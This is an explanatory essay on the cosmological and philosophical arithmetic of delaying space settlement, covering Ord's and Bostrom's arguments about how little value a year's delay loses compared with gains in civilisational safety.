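Under this pattern of growth, the last year before the end is worth k times as much as the average year. A one-year delay in effect removes that last year, so it loses k/T of the total. That is 1/T if the last year is average, and 4/T if it is worth four times the average.

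Three simple patterns give three values of k:

- **Constant value per year (k = 1).** A civilisation fills its territory soon after setting out and then produces the same value v every year. The total is v × T.
- **Stock value from a growing sphere (k = 3).** A civilisation spreads in all directions at a speed s and values the matter and energy it secures. After T years it holds a sphere of radius sT, whose volume is (4/3)π(sT)³.
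- **Flow value from a growing sphere (k = 4).** The civilisation spreads in the same way, but each place produces value every year. The value produced in year t is proportional to t³, and adding up t³ from 0 to T gives T⁴/4.

Ord describes the same two spheres by their value per year, which he takes to grow with the cube of time for flow value and the square of time for stock value. Stock value grows with the square because the new resources a civilisation secures each year lie on the surface of its sphere. Added up over the years, flow value grows with the fourth power of time and stock value with the cube.

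### Three possible end dates

Ord mentions three time spans that make useful test cases. A typical species lasts about a million years, the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion, and stars could support life for at least a thousand times longer. The table shows the share of total value that a year's delay removes, using 100 trillion years for the last case.

| Pattern of value | End in 1 million years | End in 1 billion years | End in 100 trillion years |
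|---|---|---|---|
| Constant per year (k = 1) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Stock value, growing sphere (k = 3) | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| Flow value, growing sphere (k = 4) | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 5.5 billion |

Neither sphere is realistic if the end is only a million years away. Ships travelling close to light speed could cross the Milky Way in about 100,000 years, but they could not reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is 2.5 million light years away. Value per year would level off early, so k would be close to 1. Slower ships would still be spreading through the Milky Way when the end came. Since most of its stars lie in a thin disc, the settled area would grow with the square of time, making k about 2 for stock value and 3 for flow value.

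In a billion years, ships that maintain at least a third of the speed of light could travel more than 300 million light years, far enough for the uneven distribution of matter to average out. The expansion of space adds 3% or 4% to the costs in the table.

Over 100 trillion years, the expansion of the universe makes the loss far larger than the rule gives. The rule gives a loss of 1 in 33 trillion for stock value and 1 in 25 trillion for flow value. But the share of stock value lost is 3/r, where r is the frontier's comoving radius in light years, and r never exceeds 16.5 billion. The loss of stock value therefore levels off at 1 in 5.5 billion, however late the end comes. The actual loss is already twice what the rule gives if the end is 27 billion years away.

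This floor doesn't apply to the row for constant value, because that row describes a civilisation that stays within a fixed territory. A civilisation that never intended to leave the Local Group would lose only time by waiting, and that time would be one part in 100 trillion of its future.

The largest loss in the table is four parts in a million. A year's delay would cause a 1% loss only if a growing sphere that produces flow value ended within about 400 years of departure.

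Nobody knows the end date, and this uncertainty tends to lower the cost of delay. Suppose an outside event will end the future after either a million or a billion years, with equal odds, and that value follows the k = 4 pattern. The longer future then holds a trillion times as much value, because 1,000⁴ is a trillion. A year's delay loses about 4 parts in a billion of the expected total, almost exactly the same share as if the longer future were certain.

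A permanently slower expansion would lose far more than a late start. If the frontier always advanced 1% more slowly, it would enclose about 3% less volume, the same loss as from a delay of roughly 170 million years. Ord calls this a "slow-down", but he suspects that many apparent changes of pace only change when things happen, because somebody else would have taken the same step later. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five places.

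### When every year costs the same percentage

The cost of delay is small only if value grows by a smaller percentage each year. A quantity that grows as the cube of time increases by about 3% a year after a century, 0.3% a year after a millennium and 0.000003% a year after 100 million years. Exponential growth stays at the same percentage every year.

Suppose value per year grows at a rate g right up to a fixed end. Over a long future, the total is then proportional to e^(gT), where e is about 2.718. Leaving a year late replaces T with T − 1, which multiplies the total by e^(−g). The share lost is

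1 − e^(−g) ≈ g

At 2% growth, each year of delay reduces the total value of the future by about 2%, whether the end is a thousand or a trillion years away. A 35-year delay loses half of that value, and a century's delay loses 86%. Ord notes that, as a special feature of exponential growth, shifting the curve in time has the same effect as making every future moment better or worse by a fixed proportion.

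In this case, the argument that delay loses little fails outright. The loss of galaxies that pass out of reach is also nearly proportional, but it is one part in 5.5 billion, and the 2% loss here is about 110 million times larger.

Rapid growth today is not enough to produce such a loss, because the growth has to continue until the end. Imagine that value per year grows by 2% for a long time, reaches a plateau and stays there for L years. The growth phase is worth about 50 years at the level of the plateau, because 1 divided by 0.02 is 50. The whole future is therefore worth L + 50 of those years, and a year's delay removes one of them:

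loss as a share ≈ 1/(L + 50)

If there is no plateau, the loss is 2%. A 50-year plateau halves it to 1%, and a 950-year plateau reduces it to 0.1%. If the plateau lasts a billion years, the loss is one part in a billion, and the long period of exponential growth beforehand hardly matters.

Discounting produces a proportional loss even when value does not grow. If people count each benefit as worth 1% less for every year they wait, a delay that moves the whole future back by a year makes it worth 1% less to them today. At that rate, distant galaxies would play almost no part in the decision, because a benefit 10,000 years away would count about 10^43 times less than the same benefit now, and nobody could reach even Andromeda by then. Even at a millionth of 1% a year, the loss from discounting would be 55 times the loss of the outer shell.

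Ord rejects discounting wellbeing in principle. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when benefits came, as long as the benefits went to others. He notes that most moral philosophers reject a preference for earlier wellbeing, as did the economists Arthur Pigou, Frank Ramsey and Roy Harrod. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, one participant suggests that the rate should be slightly above zero because humanity might not survive to enjoy later benefits. Ord prefers to account for that risk directly by comparing futures of different lengths. This lets the risk change over time and depend on what people do, which a constant discount rate does not. The danger of dying out while waiting is a separate cost of delay.

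### Can value keep growing exponentially?

Physical limits make it hard to believe that exponential growth could continue for millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in the forum post *Will the vast majority of technological progress happen in ...*, calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that growth cannot continue at anything like the present rate.

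This argument concerns economic output, and value might behave differently. Value could in principle keep rising if people found ever better ways to use the same atoms. But the number of atoms within reach grows only as fast as the sphere does, so for exponential growth to continue, each atom would have to yield exponentially more value. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on what advanced civilisations might do with their resources, allows that value could rise faster than in proportion to those resources. That would raise k without making growth exponential. For example, if value were proportional to the square of the resources secured, k would be 6 instead of 3.

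Ord also doubts that value has grown exponentially even in the past. It probably has if a period's value is proportional to the number of people alive, but probably has not on most other theories. He points out that a given percentage increase in income may improve wellbeing by only a fixed amount. If so, the wellbeing of a population of constant size whose incomes grew exponentially would rise linearly. Total wellbeing over time would then be proportional to T², so k would be 2, and a year's delay a million years before the end would lose two parts in a million of the total value.

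Ord suggests cubic growth as a more plausible pattern for a civilisation that spreads through space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses the same pattern in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, where he asks whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions well enough for the far future to matter in practice. In his working example, a charity has $1 million to spend either on public health in poor countries or on reducing risks to civilisation. He estimates that the health programmes would provide the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life, and asks whether reducing risks has a higher expected value.

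The answer depends partly on how much value a surviving civilisation would create, so Tarsney builds two models. In the cubic growth model, people eventually settle other star systems, and the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time as they gain access to more resources. In the steady state model, they stay on Earth and growth eventually falls to zero. In both models, later events can wipe out the difference the money made. A civilisation the charity saved might destroy itself anyway, or another intelligent species might evolve where the first had died out. He observes that this possibility acts like a discount rate on attempts to make a lasting difference.

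He mentions faster space settlement as one way to improve the far future, but he studies changes that put the world in a different lasting state instead, so his cubic model does not measure the cost of delay. His paper does make a case for cubic growth that does not depend on optimistic assumptions. He rules out travel faster than light, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper lists the speed of interstellar travel among the assumptions he deliberately made unfavorable to his own conclusion. Over very long periods, even cubic growth is an overestimate, because the expansion of space eventually stops it.

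The case against endless exponential growth is strong, but growth could still continue to the end of a short future. If a civilisation grew by 2% a year until an asteroid destroyed it after 500 years, each year of delay would have reduced its total value by about 2%.

### When a delay postpones the end too

The asteroid would arrive on the same date whatever people did. In his essay for Forethought, Ord contrasts such outside events with ends that a civilisation brings on itself, such as by fighting a nuclear war, using up its resources too soon, or slowly declining through bureaucracy and decadence. Delaying expansion may postpone these ends.

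In the earlier example of a five-year future with a fixed end, a year's delay reduced the total from 29 to 20. If the end also moves back a year, the values become 1, 1, 2, 6, 10 and 10, and the total rises from 29 to 30. The civilisation still goes through every stage and gets one more year at its present level.

Ord finds that if the end date moves by the same amount as everything else, an advance of δt loses about v₀ × δt, where v₀ is today's value per year. A delay of δt gains about that amount and loses nothing at the end. This reverses if today's value is negative, as some people think it is because of the suffering of farmed animals. An extra year at the present level would then make things worse.

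Ord argues that economists overlooked this because they usually model a future with no end. In such a future, moving the curve earlier always brings more of it into the period considered, and there are no final years for an advance to cut off.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an economic model in which the danger can also be delayed. It considers a one-year pause in science just before a period in which new technology might destroy civilisation. The pause delays by a year both that period and the safer era that survivors would reach afterwards. The model assumes that this era is equally good whenever it starts, so the pause reduces its value only through discounting.

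A civilisation that spreads to other galaxies still loses something by delaying, even if its end date moves back by the same amount, because space expands in the meantime. Suppose the civilisation always lasts a billion years after departure. If it leaves a year late, its ships have just as long to travel, but the galaxies are slightly further apart. At present, distances between them grow by one part in 14.4 billion a year. The comoving radius the ships can cover shrinks by that fraction, so the volume they can settle shrinks by three times as much, or one part in 4.8 billion. If the civilisation lasts much longer, the loss from a year's delay levels off at one part in 5.5 billion.

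Ord's general result, which does not account for expansion, therefore applies to a civilisation that would die out before leaving its own galaxy. A civilisation that spreads widely and then dies of its own actions still loses about one part in five billion for each year it delays expansion, but it gains an extra year of life on its home planet.

### Does the result survive random extinction?

Real civilisations have no end date fixed in advance. One reader of Ord's essay objected online that it seemed implausible for advancing progress to bring small benefits for perhaps billions of years and then a huge loss at one particular moment. This reader expected the effects of present actions to fade within a few centuries at most. Ord replied that the essay concerns a shift in everything at once, including science, institutions and values. He argued that the quality of life in the year 3000 will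 depend mainly on how far these have developed by then, so there is no obvious reason for the shift to wear off.

Another reader offered a proof that does not need a predictable end. Let q be the level of progress, and let it rise and fall at random. Suppose the chance of extinction in any year depends only on q, and that the past affects the future only through the current level. Now compare a civilisation at level q₀ with one that jumps straight to a higher level, q₁. The expected value of starting at q₀ has two parts:

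E(q₀) = (expected value before reaching q₁) + P × E(q₁)

P is the chance of ever reaching q₁. If P is 1, the jump loses only what the civilisation would have produced on the way, so Ord's result holds even though nobody knows when the end will come. The first version of the proof left out P. Its author corrected this in a follow-up comment and added that the conclusion could change if P were small.

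The jump can add value even when P, the chance of surviving from q₀ to q₁, is high. Suppose the future from q₀ is worth 1,000 units on average, of which 1 unit comes before the civilisation reaches q₁. If it is certain to get there, the future from q₁ is worth 999 units, so the jump loses 1 unit. If P is 99%, the future from q₁ is worth 999/0.99, or about 1,009 units, so the jump gains about 9. The two starting points are equally good when P is 99.9%. If the whole future from q₀ is worth a billion times as much as the stretch before q₁, any extinction risk above one in a billion during that stretch makes the jump worthwhile. For a delay, the gains and losses are reversed.

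The proof therefore answers the objection about randomness but doesn't establish whether the effect is positive or negative. That depends largely on whether the risk comes from taking a particular step or from time passing. A dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever people perform it, so delaying it postpones the risk without adding to it. A standoff between nuclear powers carries some risk every year, so the total risk grows the longer it lasts. Ord covers both possibilities in the footnotes to his Forethought essay. In the first case, the curve showing the chance of having survived to each date shifts with progress. In the second, the yearly risk shifts instead, and an advance can skip part of it.

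### Weighing fixed ends against moving ones

Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely. According to the Forethought essay, the fossil record suggests that natural causes have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any century. At that rate, a natural end would be more than 100,000 years away on average. If humanity dies out within the next few thousand years, its own activities are therefore the more likely cause.

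A fixed end can still dominate the calculation when it is unlikely, because a delay loses more there than it gains with a moving end. Let p be the chance that the end is fixed, and vτ the value of a year at the end. A year's delay then loses (vτ − v₀) with probability p and gains v₀ with probability 1 − p. These balance when

p = v₀/vτ

Ord suggests that if the final years were ten times as good as present ones, a chance of more than 10% that the end date is fixed would make advancing progress good on average, and delaying it bad. If the final years included the output of billions of galaxies, even a one-in-a-billion chance could be enough. He calls this a promising way to defend the value of progress. On this argument, delay does lose value, but only the small amount in the table, unless value is still growing quickly when the end comes.

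The same algebra applies when a delay postpones the end by less than the length of the delay. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a one-year delay breaks even when it postpones the end by nine-tenths of a year. Ord suggests a more detailed version that splits the yearly risk of extinction into one part that depends on the calendar date and another that depends on progress.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, argues that futures with fixed ends should count for more because they are probably better. A civilisation that destroys itself probably does so early, before it has spread far and while power is concentrated and decisions are poor. One that lasts until an outside event ends it has probably avoided those faults. So even if the two kinds of future are equally likely, most of the value lies in those with fixed ends, where faster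 progress helps.

That comparison uses the total value of each future, which is not quite what matters under Ord's formula. A future could be enormously valuable because it was long, but a delay would lose nothing if the last year were no better than the present one. The reply is more persuasive where it links survival to spreading through space, because a civilisation spread over many galaxies would also have far better final years.

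The reply also lists weaknesses in its own argument. Futures that end in self-destruction might be 15 times as likely as those with fixed ends, and those with fixed ends only ten times as valuable, in which case slowing down would be better. Technologies that look harmless can lead to dangerous ones, as early atomic research did. The odds also depend on the choice, because hurrying may make a civilisation more likely to destroy itself.

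## How the cost depends on what is valued

The figure of one part in 5.5 billion comes from valuing every galaxy and every year equally. Some other views about what makes a galaxy worth reaching give the same figure. Under others, a year's delay loses billions of times less value, or even produces a gain.

S(t) is the value a single galaxy still has for travellers who reach it t years from now. If they arrive δ years late, they lose S(t) − S(t + δ), so the loss depends on how fast the galaxy loses value while nobody is there. With pure stock value, S never falls, and they lose nothing by arriving late. With pure flow value, S falls each year by that year's output. On either view, travellers who never arrive lose all of the galaxy's value.

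### Stars that burn on their own schedule

If a delay shifts the whole curve of value later in time and the end date is fixed, the value of the final years is lost. This does not hold for a civilisation that lives on starlight, because the stars keep burning during the delay.

If a star gives 10 units of light in each of its first three years, 5 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth, travellers who are there from the start collect 36 units. Travellers who arrive a year late miss the first year and collect 26. Sliding the curve by a year would instead give them 0, 10, 10, 10 and 5, a total of 35, which puts their loss at 1 unit when it is really 10.

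Ord models this case as a "temporary advancement", or the reverse for a delay. The shift lasts while the civilisation grows to its full size and then wears off, so the stars still fade on their usual schedule. He notes that Bostrom had this kind of shift in mind in *Astronomical Waste*. When a shift wears off, the loss depends on the level at that point. Using the final level, which is close to zero for a starlit civilisation, would wrongly suggest that delay causes no loss or is even beneficial. Whether the end date is fixed or moving also no longer matters.

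In the temporary model, a late civilisation eventually catches up completely. In expanding space, it catches up only in the galaxies it reaches, so the loss of the outer shell must be added to the temporary loss.

*Red Dwarfs and the End of the Main Sequence* (Adams, Laughlin and Graves, 2004) describes the Milky Way's expected light output over the next ten trillion years, assuming one last burst of star formation when it collides with Andromeda. The output stays roughly constant for about 800 billion years, because small stars brighten almost enough to make up for the large ones that die. It then declines gently for about seven trillion years and drops rapidly once even the smallest stars run out of hydrogen. On this account, most of the light comes long before the end of the stellar era.

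Within 138 billion years, travellers at light speed get to 99.9% of the galaxies they can ever reach, so they arrive at nearly all of them while the galaxies still shine at full strength. To estimate the loss, suppose every galaxy shines at full strength for 800 billion years and then fades linearly to nothing by eight trillion years. Each galaxy then gives out as much light in total as it would in 4.4 trillion years at full strength.

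- A civilisation that stays in the Local Group loses one bright year by waiting a year, or 1 part in 4.4 trillion of its future, instead of the 1 in 100 trillion it would lose with constant output.
- A civilisation that spreads as far as it can still loses 1 part in 5.5 billion. Late arrivals now make up about 9% of that loss instead of 0.4%, because the galaxies in the shell have fewer productive years to lose.

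Starlight would have to run out very early to change the second figure much. If all the useful light ended 30 billion years from now, the loss would rise to about 1 part in 3.7 billion.

Another reason Ord gives for not worrying about unused starlight is that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Matter spiralling into a black hole through an accretion disc, the hot gas around it, gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, more than 80 times as much energy from the same material. A civilisation that could harvest this energy would lose very little by letting the stars burn unattended for a while. If it waited one year to set out, it would reach the median galaxy about five years late, and the starlight missed there would be roughly 1 part in 70 trillion of the energy available.

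This reply depends on engineering that nobody knows how to do, as Ord acknowledges. If it proves impossible, starlight remains the main source of energy and the figures in the list above apply. If it works, most of a galaxy's value lies in its matter, and nearly all of that matter will still be there for a late arrival.

Some matter becomes harder to use during the delay. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* estimates that about 2.5% of the material going into new stars ends up in black holes. Their energy may still be usable, but nobody can build anything out of them. If a galaxy with 50 billion solar masses of ordinary matter forms one solar mass of new stars a year, it loses about one part in two trillion of its matter to black holes annually. Over five years that is one part in 400 billion, far less than the loss of the shell, and the rate should fall as star formation slows.

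### Saving matter for a colder universe

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argue that a civilisation might do best to collect matter early and leave it unused for more than a trillion years. They assume that the civilisation wants to compute as much as possible, either as an end in itself or because computing would support minds, knowledge or whatever else it values.

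Their argument rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, that is, by keeping its intermediate results and then retracing its steps. It still has to erase bits to correct errors.

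The coldest surroundings available without refrigeration are the cosmic microwave background, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Its temperature falls in proportion as space expands, so a joule of energy can erase more and more bits. The paper estimates that this cooling will end about 1.4 trillion years from now, when faint radiation from the cosmic horizon will keep the temperature from falling below about 10^−30 degrees. A joule used then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used today. At that rate, the mass of the Earth could power more computing than the whole observable universe could now.

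Such a civilisation loses no value from the lost years themselves. Light-speed travellers enter even the last light year of their range after roughly 400 billion years, about a trillion years before the best time to start computing. If they reach a galaxy five years late, or five million, its matter is still there. A year's delay loses only the matter in the outer shell, which is 1 part in 5.5 billion of the matter within reach.

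Starting the computing itself late would hardly matter either. The machines would have to run extremely slowly, because every erasure warms them and they take a long time to cool. If they had to finish by some deadline, the amount of computing would grow only with the fourth root of the time available. Proton decay might end the work in about 10^34 years at the earliest. With that much time left, starting a year late would reduce the total computing by 1 part in 4 × 10^34, by the k/T rule with k = ¼.

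The gain of 10^30 is an upper bound. The background will cool to about 10^−8 kelvin in some 270 billion years. Below that temperature, quantum effects limit error correction and further cooling stops helping, which would reduce the gain to a few hundred million. Ord warns that it may be impossible to build hardware that works at anything like these temperatures.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument for waiting altogether. Sandberg and his co-authors had suggested that we see no aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox, because the aliens are aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue that erasing one bit of error uses up one bit of negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder. This is true at any temperature, so erasing bits does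 not require a cold background.

A civilisation with a store of matter that is hot in one part and cold in another can run an engine on the heat flowing between them. The engine can erase a computer's memory by moving the memory's disorder into the cold part, until the two parts reach the same temperature. The total number of erasures depends on how far the store was from equilibrium at the start, not on the background temperature. The universe is full of matter that is out of equilibrium, so the civilisation can start computing at once without giving up anything later.

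Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would pay once the civilisation had brought all the matter within reach under its control and used up every difference inside it. The only difference left would then be between its matter and the cooling background. If the matter is R times as hot as the background, the number of possible erasures is proportional to

R − 1 − ln R

Starting from equal temperatures, a civilisation that used the temperature difference each time the background temperature halved would get 0.31 units from each halving, or 0.61 from two. If it waited for both halvings, it would get 1.61. But even at that stage, it could put off waiting by boxing in some of the background radiation and using it as another store, for as long as it had spare matter to build containers.

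This objection seems right for the universe as it is today, although Bennett and colleagues caution that a more realistic model of the far future might change the details on both sides. It hardly affects how much is lost by leaving late. Matter still holds its negentropy until it is used, and they conclude that the cooling background is an extra reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter that is already inert. The loss of the shell therefore still counts in full. Late arrival again causes some loss, because uncontrolled stars add disorder to the background and use up negentropy that a civilisation could have used.

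### When more galaxies add little

Some goals don't require billions of galaxies. If knowledge has value only when a whole civilisation can share it, settling places that will lose contact with the rest adds little. The largest useful territory is then a cluster of galaxies that gravity holds together.

A single enormous calculation is another such goal. Ord considers using a billion distant galaxies for it, with the results sent back before expansion cuts the galaxies off in about 150 billion years. This computing would have to happen while the universe was still fairly warm. If late computing works as Sandberg and his co-authors suggest, about as much could be done in one galaxy after a wait of 500 billion years. Losing three galaxies at the rim would make almost no difference to either goal, because both depend on reaching a good cluster, and the nearby ones will stay within reach for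 tens of billions of years.

On other views, value itself has a ceiling. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), in an essay written with Fin Moorhouse, compares these views with linear ones, on which twice the resources can support twice the value. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The shell lost to delay also counts in full, so waiting a year loses 1 part in 5.5 billion of the possible value.

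A ceiling on value changes the cost of delay only if a civilisation can get near it. Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, including the parts we can't reach. The universe may be vast or infinite and hold many other civilisations, so ours would add only a tiny amount to the total value. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens is almost a straight line. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat views with this kind of ceiling as linear in practice, which leaves the cost of delay unchanged.

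It does fall if the ceiling applies to the difference our own civilisation makes, and if that ceiling is low. As an illustration, let the value of holding N galaxies be

V = N/(N + h)

where h is the number of galaxies that gets halfway to the ceiling. Losing a small share of the galaxies then reduces V by that share multiplied by h/(N + h). If it takes all 17.5 billion galaxies to get halfway, a year's delay costs 1 part in 11 billion. If one galaxy is enough, it costs about 1 part in 10^20.

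MacAskill and Moorhouse think low ceilings of this kind are hard to defend. Someone who held such a view could choose an option even when an alternative gave the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. They think the opposite view, that value rises faster than resources, is worse, because it implies that people should accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. If value were proportional to the square of the number of galaxies, a year's delay would lose 1 part in 2.8 billion of the value, twice the usual figure.

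Someone unsure which view is right could average the costs. If there is a 10% chance that value is linear and a 90% chance that it has a low ceiling, the average is about 1 in 55 billion. This average treats the best possible future as equally important on both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider that implausible, because discovering that the reachable universe was a billion times larger would then make the linear view count a billion times less. The methods they prefer give the linear view more weight, which would move the cost back towards 1 in 5.5 billion.

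### Ceilings on each year, and averages

Ord's method also allows for a ceiling on the value produced in each year. Suppose a civilisation with a few galaxies already produces nearly as much value per year as one with billions. The shell of galaxies lost to delay is then worth almost nothing, but value still adds up across years, so starting a year late loses one year of value at the highest level.

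If that level lasts until the end of the stellar era, the cost is 1 part in 100 trillion. Fading stars need not bring the end any closer, because even if each of the 17.5 billion available galaxies dimmed to a billionth of its former brightness, together they would still give out more light than one galaxy does now.

On average views, the value of the future depends on how well people live and not on how many there are. One version takes the average wellbeing of the people alive each year and adds it up over all years. Settling more galaxies with equally happy people doesn't change the average. A year's delay replaces a year at the final average with one at today's, so if people eventually live ten times as well as now, the loss is nine-tenths of a year at the final average, out of 100 trillion years. Views that favour people alive now are different because those people bear the loss from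 a delay directly.

Another version takes a single average over everyone who ever lives. Ord's method does not work here, because the value of one period depends on how many people live in all the others. As a rough estimate, if 10^22 stars each supported ten billion people, Bostrom's figure for biological humans, and each person lived for a century, about 10^44 people would live over 100 trillion years. An extra year at today's population adds the equivalent of about 10^8 lives at today's standard, which would lower the average by around one part in 10^36. Losing the shell would not change the average if people there lived as well as everyone else.

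### A future no better than the present, or worse than nothing

The smallest possible cost is zero, if value per year has already reached its lasting level. Ord mentions a future in which people live modestly, in harmony with nature, for about a million years. If that is as good as anything else they could do, they gain nothing by setting out for other galaxies, so delay has no cost.

If life eventually becomes 1% better than it is now and stays that way for the rest of the million years, delaying the improvement by a year loses just 1 part in 100 million or so of the total value. That is a larger share than the shell represents, but only because a million-year future on one planet is so much smaller than a future across the reachable universe.

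If the settled galaxies would contain more suffering than happiness, a year's delay would prevent 1 part in 5.5 billion of the harm, because the civilisation would reach about three fewer galaxies and start later in the others. A good future would lose the same fraction of its value, since a smaller sphere contains proportionally less of everything, good and bad. The fraction is so small that anyone who expected a bad future would have much more reason to try to change it than to postpone it by a year.

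The more heavily suffering weighs against happiness, the less likely a bad future has to be for delay to be a gain on average. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If the galaxies will contain either happiness or an equal amount of suffering, delay is a gain when the chance of suffering is above 20% with a weight of 4, or above about 9% with a weight of 10. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, which makes the chance of suffering less likely to exceed either threshold.

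Delay is attractive even in an almost entirely happy future if the value of good things has a low ceiling and the badness of bad things has no limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss views that add up good and bad things separately before applying a ceiling. On these views, once the good is close to its ceiling, another galaxy adds almost nothing to it but still brings whatever suffering occurs there, so a civilisation would do better to miss the outer shell. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if one solar system were enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and bad things counted as heavily as good ones, a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars could fall short of a mostly great future because of a single star system's worth of suffering.

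The table gives the cost of a year's delay on each view. Figures that depend on the length of the future are based on a stellar era of 100 trillion years, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| What is valued | What a year's delay loses | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight in every reachable galaxy, fading by eight trillion years | The shell and some bright years elsewhere | 1 in 5.5 billion |
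| Starlight in the Local Group only, fading by eight trillion years | One bright year | 1 in 4.4 trillion |
| Matter and energy, whenever used | The shell | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| Computing in a much colder universe | The shell | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| One shared project in a single cluster | Almost nothing while good clusters remain in reach | Close to zero |
| The square of the number of galaxies | The shell, counted twice | 1 in 2.8 billion |
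| Total value, with a ceiling for the entire universe | The shell | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| Total value, with a ceiling that one galaxy gets halfway to | A trace of the shell's value | 1 in 10^20 |
| Value per year, with a low ceiling | One year at the highest level | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Average wellbeing in each year, rising tenfold | Nine-tenths of a year at the final level | 1 in 110 trillion |
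| Average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives | A slightly lower average | About 1 in 10^36 |
| A level of value already reached today | Nothing | Zero |
| Any linear view, if the future is bad on balance | Harm in the shell and some early harm elsewhere | A gain of 1 in 5.5 billion |

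## How the small share is used to argue for caution

If a year's delay loses only one part in 5.5 billion of what a civilisation could achieve, the civilisation can afford to wait a long time for a small improvement in its prospects. Bostrom and Ord both reach this conclusion. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Any delay that people could realistically choose loses a tiny share of the value of the future.
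2. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of potential, loses nearly all of it.
3. Some delays lower the risk of such a catastrophe.
4. Even a slight gain in safety therefore repays a long delay.

A catastrophe of this kind means losing nearly everything, almost by definition. Whether delays lower the risk depends on how people behave, which cannot be worked out from the geometry of expanding space.

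### How many years a percentage point is worth

Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He doesn't show how he reached his estimate, but 10 million years is one per cent of a billion years. He concludes that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of worthwhile lives should put safety far ahead of speed.

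Ord starts from the shrinking sphere of reachable galaxies. He argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings an improvement of one part in five billion in a civilisation's chance of surviving until launch, the speed of its ships, or the quality of what it builds. In *The Precipice*, he uses the small yearly loss to reject what he calls a "grand strategy of haste".

The two estimates differ because Bostrom counts lost time and Ord counts lost galaxies. On Ord's figures, 1% of the reachable galaxies pass out of reach in 55 million years, so a one-percentage-point gain in safety is worth a delay of at least that long, which is over five times Bostrom's minimum.

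Bostrom's method gives a sensible answer here only because he measures the life of galaxies in billions of years. The Local Group's total starlight equals about 4.4 trillion years of output at full strength, and one per cent of that is 44 billion years. A civilisation that waited 44 billion years would lose more than 99.9% of the galaxies it could have reached. If it wants other galaxies, the expansion of space limits how long it can wait far more than the life of the stars does.

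### The break-even delay

Let p be the chance that a civilisation survives and settles other galaxies if it leaves as soon as it can, and let q be the chance if it waits D years. Let V be the value of the future if it succeeds without waiting. Leaving at once has an expected value of p × V. Waiting has an expected value of about

q × V × (1 − D/5.5 billion)

For small gains, the two are equal when

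D ≈ (q − p)/p × 5.5 billion years

This is the break-even delay, the longest delay that the improvement would make up for. The fraction (q − p)/p is the relative gain in the chance of survival.

Suppose waiting raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.1%, a relative gain of one part in 900. A ten-year delay loses only one part in 550 million of the reachable universe, roughly 600,000 times less than the gain. The loss would match the gain only after a delay of about 6 million years. To offset a ten-year delay, the chance of survival would have to rise by just 0.00000016 percentage points.

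The same tenth of a percentage point makes up for a longer delay if survival is less likely to begin with. A rise from 10% to 10.1% is a relative gain of 1%, which makes up for a delay of about 55 million years. For large gains, the rule slightly overstates the delay. It gives 1.1 billion years for a rise from 50% to 60%, but the true figure is about 1 billion, because a billion-year delay loses 16.6% of the galaxies and 60% × 0.834 is about 50%.

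If a year's delay loses a different share of the future, the break-even delay in years is the relative gain divided by that share. The table shows this delay for the rise from 90% to 90.1%.

| Assumption about the future | Loss from a year's delay | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows by 2% a year until a fixed end | 2% | 20 days |
| Constant value until an end in a million years | 1 in 1 million | 1,100 years |
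| Flow value from a growing sphere, ending in a billion years | 1 in 250 million | 280,000 years |
| Value spread evenly over the reachable galaxies, with a very long future | 1 in 5.5 billion | 6 million years |
| Starlight in the Local Group only | 1 in 4.4 trillion | 4.9 billion years |

The improvement outweighs the loss from a ten-year delay in every row except the top one. With 2% growth until the end, waiting ten years would lose 18% of the value. If the chance of survival were already 90%, even perfect safety would not make up for that loss.

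### Faster ships and better societies

Ord's figure for speed is more conservative than necessary. Because the number of galaxies within range rises with the cube of the ships' speed, a speed gain of one part in five billion adds three parts in five billion to that number and makes up for about three years of delay, not one. The break-even delay is the relative gain in speed multiplied by 16.5 billion years. Raising the ships' speed from 50% to 51% of light speed would make up for a delay of about 330 million years.

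Quality counts in the same way as survival. If waiting made every settled galaxy 1% better, the expected value of the whole future would rise by 1%, enough to offset a delay of 55 million years. In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill recommends thinking of the value of the future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. Improving either factor by a given percentage improves the total by the same percentage.

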